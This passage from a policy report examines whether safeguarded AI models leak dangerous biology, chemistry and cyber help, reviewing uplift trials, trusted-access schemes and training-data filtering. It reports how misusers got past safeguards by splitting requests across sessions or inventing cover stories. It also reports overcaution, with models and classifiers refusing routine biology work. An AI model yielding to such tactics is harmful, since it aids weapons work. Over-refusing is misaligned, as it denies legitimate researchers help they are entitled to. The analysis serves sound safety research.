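Detection may also come too late. Anthropic's September report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, dividing the work among many sessions. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that no longer depended on Claude.

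All account-level monitoring requires the developer to keep people's conversations for a while and sometimes to read them. Some business customers pay for services that store nothing, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality, which leaves the developer no history to review. Anthropic found that the platform in its first case used such a service. Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for its Fable model to detect misuse, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

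Most people whose conversations are reviewed will have done nothing dangerous. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also says that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets to Claude that can be valuable for defence. A government might welcome these disclosures, but a scientist with unpublished results might well move to a company that keeps no records, or to a free model, where nobody would be watching for the dangerous cases either.

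## Do people using guarded models gain dangerous skills?

In trials run in 2025, novices who used AI models answered hard biology questions much better than novices with only the internet, but were no more likely to finish a long laboratory project. Neither finding shows whether partial answers leak dangerous capability, because none of the trials compared people whose model gave partial answers with people whose model refused.

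### Hard questions at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten of the novices, most of whom had studied subjects like English, psychology or film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding task under one of the two conditions. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest task. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

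Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large gain. The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. The 4.16 appears to be an *odds ratio*, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.053, and 4.16 times that is 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%.

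On questions about virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the comparison with experts favors the novices. Models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On questions about molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%.

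Models didn't help on one long virology task, where the internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this meant participants mainly had to read information rather than search for it. If they are right, much of the models' value on the other tasks may have come from finding the relevant information. High-level answers can also do this, for example by naming the right paper without giving any procedure.

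The participants' opinions fit this explanation. They most often rated conceptual explanations (35%) and information retrieval (25%) as the most useful help, and only 12% chose error detection. A policy of withholding operational detail would still allow most explanations. But people may not know what raised their scores. Zhang and colleagues think the correction of major errors explains the gains better, because it became more common with models. Their estimate of that increase is very imprecise, ranging from 6 to 67 percentage points. About four in five participants with models also asked for a direct answer at some point, and someone can copy a correct answer without learning anything.

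### Did the safeguards get in the way?

According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The main text makes a weaker claim, that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. A language model read the participants' written notes and labelled 10.4% of participants as having struggled with refusals or safety filters. The 89.6% is everyone else, including anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it. The suggested topics for the notes included times when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but not safeguards specifically.

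Another label, "LLM refusal", also casts doubt on the method. The language model applied it to 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of those without. Participants without a model had none to refuse them, so the label must often have marked something other than a refusal.

A lack of difficulty could also mean that the questions didn't warrant a refusal. They were benchmark questions, many of them about laboratory technique, and developers may have been content for their models to answer them. But when the researchers ran four models without participants on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. Some participants also had experience in testing or prompting language models, so they may have been better than most novices at getting past a refusal.

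The study therefore shows that people can gain a lot from models sold with safeguards, but not which replies helped them. All the models it names came out before GPT-5, so it didn't test OpenAI's safe-completion training. Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to favour helpful replies within its policy, so participants probably received some partial answers. Estimating leakage would require sorting the replies by whether the developers' policies allowed them, then measuring how much each kind helped.

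### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. The research group Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, where they worked without instruction on tasks that imitate rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

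The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The model group did slightly worse on the main outcome, by a margin that chance could easily produce. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, notes that one or two lucky participants could change a result this small. The gain in growing cells is more convincing, since the model group succeeded about six days sooner, a statistically significant difference. Its higher success rate was also significant among participants who attended regularly, though not quite among all participants. But the researchers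 tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would appear significant by chance.

At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the model group also reached the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

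This trial came closer than the computer-based one to testing unrestricted models. Its models ran without safety classifiers, although their training to refuse some requests may still have had an effect. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, became available to participants on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial was not designed to measure partial answers, but it suggests a rough upper limit on how much they help. If a model with few restrictions hardly helps novices finish the work, partial answers from the same model probably can't help them much either. This limit applies only to novices and mid-2025 models, and it is not very low, since the plausible range extends to 2.62.

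In an earlier and much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Experts gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which could have hidden some of the model's effect. The paper reports that one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two, but it gives the total as three. The researchers say the study was too small for statistically significant results.

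### The models gave wrong advice

Some people thought models had helped so little in the Active Site trial because laboratory work depends on skills no chatbot can teach. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, partly supports the second explanation.

They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before doing any work by hand. A good model should be able to make that choice from the sequences alone. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the right ones. But many also requested wrong pieces, and the participants' notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt. Another four chose the right pieces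 but the wrong method.

That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, twice the 20% rate among all 60 people. In the formula *p* = *q* × *e*, that 41% is *e*, the chance of carrying out a workable plan, and *q*, the chance of having one, was 48%. If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan and *e* had stayed the same, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12.

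That is probably too optimistic. The 29 who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the lab, in which case the other 31 would have failed more often even with good advice. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so hands-on work remained a serious obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. For a dangerous virus, the choice of pieces is operational detail that a guarded model should withhold. Withholding it matters more as models improve, because the detail is more likely to be correct. Better models may also give more accurate hints in their high-level answers, but the reanalysis didn't examine that.

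### How much skill comes only from practice?

The disagreement about tacit knowledge is older than chatbots. Zhang and colleagues, citing Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), describe specialized expertise and tacit knowledge as one of the most important historical barriers to making biological weapons. If that barrier is high, a novice will usually fail even with perfect written instructions, so a partial answer will make little difference.

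The laboratory trials give this view some support. While planning their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, but it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. People who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

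Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience offers less protection than people assume.

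They argue that the basic skills are common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a genetic engineering competition each year. This is weak evidence about someone working alone in secret, since most of those students had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory. The Active Site trial is better evidence. Researchers had expected novices to find growing cells hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without one.

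The same trial also shows the limits of this argument. Only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks, even with eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and no need to hide. Jia and colleagues could reply that bad advice caused many of the failures, and the reanalysis supports this for DNA assembly. The two sides disagree most about which skills a real attack would need, which is hard to settle in public because a detailed answer would help an attacker.

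The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence on whether models help novices plan lab work and carry it out. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% of the model group succeeded, or 3.4 times as many. Transformer also quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". That shows novices with a model can do the tasks, but measuring how much the model helped requires knowing how many would have succeeded without it.

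This dispute affects what partial answers need to leave out. If practical skill is the main obstacle, the most sensitive help is troubleshooting, which can partly replace an experienced colleague. If novices can pick up the basic skills from videos in a few weeks, written plans and general hints about which plan to choose matter more.

### Experts, chemistry and computer security

Developers have run their own trials, mostly of written plans. Anthropic tested novices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. Zhang and colleagues describe notable uplift in these tests in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards. They note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64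 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plan was not fully workable.

Trials with experts matter for leakage because an expert can supply the procedure that a high-level answer omits. In OpenAI's early experiment, its model improved accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists with PhDs and by 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but a larger gain for the biologists is what one would expect if expertise helps people use a model's answers. In reflections on the Active Site trial published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, a co-author warns that laboratory trials with experts will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

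There is less evidence from human studies on chemistry, and Gupta and colleagues could not confirm that models helped people materially more than a search engine. AISI reports that models now answer chemistry questions better than PhD-level experts, but this measures the models' knowledge, not what people can do with it.

Computer security researchers often use *capture-the-flag* contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice who learned these exercises with an AI agent, and reports that the agent helped structure the work and choose a strategy faster. It compared the novice with people who had attempted a national contest, so it can't separate the agent's effect from the novice's own ability. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) observed people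 using an AI assistant in a live contest and compared them with four systems of autonomous agents. Neither study was designed to compare guarded with unguarded models.

Trials of human skill may also be less informative in cybersecurity than in biology. If an AI agent can carry out an attack on its own, its user may gain a dangerous capability without becoming more skilled. Cybersecurity trials should therefore measure what the person and the agent achieve together, and record how much the agent did.

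### Why the existing trials can't be combined

It is tempting to estimate the effect of safeguards by comparing trials that had them with trials that didn't.

| Trial | Participants | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND (2024) | People with varied expertise, writing attack plans | Public models, whose refusals got in the way |
| OpenAI's early experiment (2024) | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, answering questions on biological threats | A research version with weaker safeguards |
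| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices in a laboratory | ChatGPT o1, on a harmless task it had little reason to restrict |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at computers | Models that refused some requests |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | No safety classifiers |

RAND's participants gained almost nothing from their guarded models, while OpenAI's gained a little from a less guarded one. But the models, tasks and scoring also differed, and any of these could explain such a small gap. In the two largest recent trials, however, participants gained much more from the models with more safeguards, presumably because one trial tested answers to questions and the other tested laboratory work. Only a trial that varies the safeguards and keeps everything else the same can isolate their effect.

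### The trial that would measure leakage

Such a trial would randomly assign people to one of four groups. One group would have only the internet. Each of the other three would also have a different version of the same model, trained to refuse risky requests, to give partial answers, or to answer everything. The success rates here are invented.

| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
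| Model that refuses | 14% |
| Model that gives partial answers | 20% |
| Unrestricted model | 40% |

The unrestricted model adds 30 percentage points of uplift, which is the most that safeguards could prevent. The model that gives partial answers adds 10 points, and even the refusing model adds four, because it still answers questions that look harmless. Switching from refusals to partial answers therefore adds six points of uplift, which a developer would have to weigh against the benefits to honest users.

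The model will sometimes break its policy and give a full answer, so the ten points don't strictly measure leakage from partial answers. Dropping participants whose transcripts contain a forbidden reply would bias the result, because the most persistent participants would probably be the most likely both to get such replies and to succeed. Without them, partial answers would look safer than they are. A better method is to add a group in which a reviewer checks each reply and replaces any forbidden content with an allowed partial answer before the participant sees it. That group's advantage over the internet group would measure leakage, as long as the reviewer made few mistakes.

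Choosing the task is difficult because participants have to work on something harmless for safety, and a guarded model will usually help with harmless work in full. If the Los Alamos volunteers had used GPT-5 to make their insulin precursor, nothing about the task would have called for it to withhold help. The researchers would have to train or instruct the model to treat the harmless organism as dangerous. The trial would then test the rule about what to withhold, and they would need a separate test of how reliably the public product applies that rule to real threats.

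The trial would also have to be large. By a standard calculation, about 30 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 40%. Detecting the difference between 14% and 20% would take about 600 per group, or 2,400 in all. A trial large enough to show that an unrestricted model is dangerous could therefore be far too small to show whether partial answers leak more than refusals. If a small trial found no difference between partial answers and refusals, that would be weak evidence that none exists.

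The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR says adding another model is straightforward once participants are recruited, because most of the costs are fixed. That would make extra groups cheaper than separate trials, but detecting small differences would still require more participants. Researchers could save some of the cost by scoring each step separately, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, and by letting people attempt later steps after failing earlier ones. They could also begin with computer-based tasks, where each person can answer many questions. But people shouldn't switch between models during a test of accumulation, because they would carry what they learned from one model to the next.

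Researchers would also need to decide in advance how large a difference matters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. In the invented example, partial answers double the success rate and the unrestricted model quadruples it, both less than fivefold. A developer might still consider a doubling unacceptable if millions of people could use the model.

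## Would refusing outright or checking who is asking leak less?

Refusing a question outright reveals less than answering it in part. But a model that refuses risky-looking questions usually answers harmless-looking ones in full, so someone who asks several of those can still learn a lot. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten questions. Each full answer gives him one unit of help, each partial answer gives him a fifth of a unit, and each refusal gives him nothing.

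| What the model does with questions it thinks risky | Questions it thinks risky | Total help |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses them | 5 | 5.0 |
| Answers them in part | 5 | 6.0 |
| Answers them in part, but is more easily worried | 7 | 4.4 |

If one model refuses five questions and another gives partial answers to the same five, the model that refuses leaks less. But a partial answer hurts an honest user less than a refusal does, so a developer that uses partial answers can be cautious about more questions. In this invented example, giving partial answers to seven questions leaks less than refusing five.

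OpenAI's models show some signs that partial answers leak less. GPT-5 withheld the firework figures that o3 had supplied and gave away less than o3 in Brown and colleagues' biology test, though partial answers may not be the reason.

### What refusals cost biologists

Refusals would be easier to defend if they fell mainly on dangerous work. Wintermute (2026) tested whether they do with BioSecBench-Refusal, a set of 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many of the combinations refused legitimate work about as often as concealed hazards, or more often, so their refusals did not single out the dangerous tasks.

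The trigger was usually a filter that the model's provider ran before the model started reasoning about the task. This is consistent with the CDC's reported trouble with the word "pathogen".

Developers also disagree about what to refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from 10 developers. On prompts that SecureBio thinks the public shouldn't get answers to, the models' results spanned more than 90 percentage points. Some of the models date from 2022 and probably know too little to be dangerous. But if a permissive model is also capable, a strict developer's refusals inconvenience its own users and only send an attacker to the permissive model.

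Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a developer choosing to over-refuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. The launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

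In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced these interventions by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped doctors and people asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Fable 5 still wouldn't handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes the same limit for chemists.

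When a Fable 5 user is blocked, the system passes the request to Opus 5 instead of refusing outright. Opus 5 is less capable but may well answer. This is easier on scientists, but the safeguard leaks whatever the weaker model provides. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September report got weeks of help from weaker models.

Scientists' own accounts show how safeguards hinder legitimate research more vividly than benchmarks do. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses AI for bioengineering and wrote in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher describes safeguards hindering the design of a Lassa fever vaccine that the Nigerian government had asked scientists to develop. These accounts show that the problem is real but not how common it is, and fewer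 come from chemists.

### Asking what the answer is for

A model could ask why the user wants to know instead of refusing. An honest reply would help it find a safer task that still meets the user's need. Reframed answers did much better than high-level ones in the tests by Uppaal and colleagues.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when honest users explain themselves. They took 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as a marketing student's question about impersonating a celebrity on social media. A language model played the user in conversations with 14 other models. For each request, the researchers counted how many items the model supplied from a checklist of harmless information the user needed, which averaged 18 items. An autograder rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counted as harmful.

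The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | Needed information supplied, first reply | After explanations | Conversations with a harmful reply, first reply | After explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

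All 14 models became more useful, but safety fell much more in some than in others. Claude Haiku 4.5 more than doubled the useful information it gave, while its share of harmful conversations rose by only 4.3 percentage points. Qwen3-Next-80B's share rose by 55.6 points.

Users' explanations weren't responsible for all of the increase in harm scores, because a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to say something harmful. GPT-5.4's average harm score, based on the worst reply in each conversation, rose by 1.3 points when users explained themselves and by 0.7 points when they only complained, reworded the request or made small talk.

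Learning the user's purpose early seems to be better. GPT-5.4 supplied 63.2% of the needed information, with an average harm score of 1.6, when the first message included the purpose, compared with 65.4% and 2.7 when it emerged later in the conversation. Some of that difference again comes from comparing one reply with the worst of several, but a model that asked once at the start might get most of the benefit with much smaller drawbacks.

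An initial hard refusal gave no lasting protection. By the end of conversations with explanations, average harm scores were between 3.0 and 3.3 whether the model had begun by refusing or by helping.

Zheng and colleagues gave their simulated users honest purposes that human annotators had checked. But the models saw only the users' words, which a liar could also have typed. The harmful replies are therefore a fair indication of what a liar with a good story could get, at least across the broad mix of topics in this test, which didn't focus on biology or computer security.

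### Why a good explanation proves little

Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask a risky question means harm. The model asks each person for a reason, and 95% of the honest people and 80% of the malicious ones give a plausible one. Among those who do, about 0.84 in 10,000 mean harm, so asking for a reason barely changes the odds. If malicious people prepared their reasons more carefully than honest people did, a plausible reason would even be slightly suspicious.

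Real attackers prepare cover stories, as the 2025 espionage group did. If the model in the ricin case had asked about the user's purpose, the user might have said it was for a chemistry class.

Asking users why they want the information still has some value. A careless person with harmful intent may tell the truth, and a false explanation gives an investigator something to check if the account later looks suspicious. Asking also lets the model fit its answer to the claimed purpose. Someone who says he is writing a safety leaflet needs warning signs and first aid, and if the model gives him only those, it matters less whether he is lying. This doesn't help when the claimed purpose requires the dangerous details, as vaccine research often does.

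### How trusted access works

*Trusted access* schemes check who users are and give vetted users fuller answers than the public gets. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organizations. The applicant has to show who they are, where they work and that they may apply on the organization's behalf, and the research has to fit the organization's mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines and medicines, public health work and supervised teaching.

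The organization also has to confirm on the form that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for more documents and can suspend access whenever it thinks it needs to. Much of this relies on the applicant's own statements, as it does when a chatbot asks users about their purpose, but a named institution that lies in a contract has far more to lose than an anonymous user.

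Approved organizations get a less restricted version of OpenAI's main models. They apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life-science research. OpenAI launched it for selected business customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). By June, OpenAI had opened it to eligible organizations worldwide, according to Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI also sponsors access for vetted developers working on pandemic preparedness, according to Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (2026).

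By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after checking their legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. It now sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can apply for Claude Mythos, whose safeguards allow more. Life scientists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through the Cyber Verification Program, whose three tiers unlock progressively riskier work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, using Mythos normally requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. Anthropic is building an alternative that would run automated monitoring on records in the customer's own storage.

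The results published so far mostly measure how much help these schemes unlock, as OpenAI's completion rates for Daybreak Blue do. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, so the public safeguards barely lowered the score, presumably because few of the tasks touched restricted biology. Anthropic gives only Mythos's score for protein design. None of these figures shows how many dishonest applicants the schemes turned away or let in, which is needed to estimate leakage.

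### Who gets left out, and who gets in

Vetting institutions is easier than vetting individuals, but much science is done on personal accounts. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a PhD student in immunology who uses a personal account paid for by the department describes being "simply limited for half of my work". The student has five years of research experience, but could join OpenAI's biology scheme only through an organization that had applied.

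OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". It offers special access to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A large drug company can easily meet such conditions. A small university laboratory in a country with frequent outbreaks may have an equally good reason to ask about a virus, but no service agreement and nobody in charge of insider threats. Relaxing the conditions would help that laboratory, but also anyone who set up a fake laboratory to get access.

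Insiders are a harder problem, because a malicious scientist with a real job passes every check. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He would have had a suitable employer and project, and years of experience.

In the earlier arithmetic for high-level answers, an expert had a 60% chance of carrying out a workable plan and a novice had 2%. On those invented figures, giving a workable plan to one malicious expert is as dangerous as giving it to 30 malicious novices. Trusted access gives full answers to a few experts and withholds them from a huge number of novices. That is probably a good trade while models add little to what experts can already do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background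 make a known weapon but couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. The trade will get worse as models improve.

In all five of Anthropic's biology cases, the company suspected that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, had hidden their identity and location, or both, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. A proper identity check could have excluded them on those grounds. But it would not have shown whether they meant harm, and it would have admitted scientists doing the same research at an approved university.

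### Can developers remove the knowledge instead?

A developer can also filter dangerous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns what they contain. Refusals and classifiers only restrict knowledge that the model still has. Filtering should therefore keep working when someone downloads a model and strips out its other safeguards, while vetting and monitoring cannot. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI, Axios reports.

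Filtering the training data worked well in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The resulting models contained much less knowledge of the subject and lost no measurable ability in unrelated ones. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore through further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. However, the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the developer removed.

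Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reported a smaller effect. Filtering reduced accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance.

A capable model can infer some of what a developer filters out of its training data, because dangerous conclusions often follow from ordinary facts. Suppose a developer deletes every document that says which methods of stealing cars are obsolete. The model still knows roughly how each method works and when manufacturers changed their locks and ignitions, so it can work out which methods are obsolete and tell a thief. A stronger model can do this from fewer clues, so filtering that works on a small model may not work on the largest ones.

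The developer could delete the histories of locks and ignitions as well. In biology, the equivalent would be removing much of virology, which vaccine researchers need. Trusted access couldn't restore it, because the unlocked model would lack it too. The developer would have to train a second model for approved users or add the material later. The approach is less promising still in computer security, since finding flaws in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing a good one.

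### What happens after the leak

How much a leak matters depends partly on controls that have nothing to do with the model. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA, and many of the companies that make it compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check their customers. The earlier formula can include this step:

*p* = *q* × *e* × *m*

Here *m* is the chance of getting the materials. In the earlier example, an expert could get whatever he needed, and a high-level answer raised his chance of success from 30% to 60%. If screening cut *m* to 10%, the same answer would raise his chance from 3% to 6%, an uplift of three percentage points instead of 30.

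Screening is still patchy. The 2024 US framework applied to buyers with federal research funding, and a May 2025 executive order told officials to revise it. Gounder argued in September 2026 that Anthropic's biology cases exposed gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research. AI can also make screening harder. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed some dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

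DNA screening does not prevent someone from making an ordinary poison or attacking a computer. Stopping poisons depends on controls over chemicals, and the nearest equivalent for computer attacks is installing security updates quickly. A developer that relies on outside controls to make its answers safe therefore needs to judge them separately for each field.

### The options compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far and on the assumption that the model follows its policy. Account-level monitoring could reduce accumulation under any option, unless people run the model on their own computers.

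| Option | Leakage per answer | Leakage by accumulation | Cost to legitimate users | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Almost none from the refusal itself | High, because harmless-looking questions still get full answers | High, especially for biologists | Good on cost, fair on accumulation |
| High-level answer | Low for most novices, possibly high for experts | Probably high, and not clearly worse than with refusals | Moderate | Weak, with no human trial |
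| Reframed answer | Probably lower than for a high-level answer | Unknown | Low if the safer task meets the need, otherwise high | Weak, mostly from autograders |
| Asking the user's purpose | Low to high, depending on the model and how well the user lies | Unknown | Low | Fair on usefulness, weak on dishonest users |
| Trusted access | Low for the public, high for a malicious insider | High for an insider, otherwise set by the public safeguards | Low for approved users, high for those who can't qualify | Good on what it unlocks in cybersecurity, weak on misuse |
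| Removing knowledge from training data | Low, unless the model can find or infer what is missing | Moderate, since ordinary facts can add up to the missing ones | High for specialists if the filter is broad | Fair for small models, weak for the largest |
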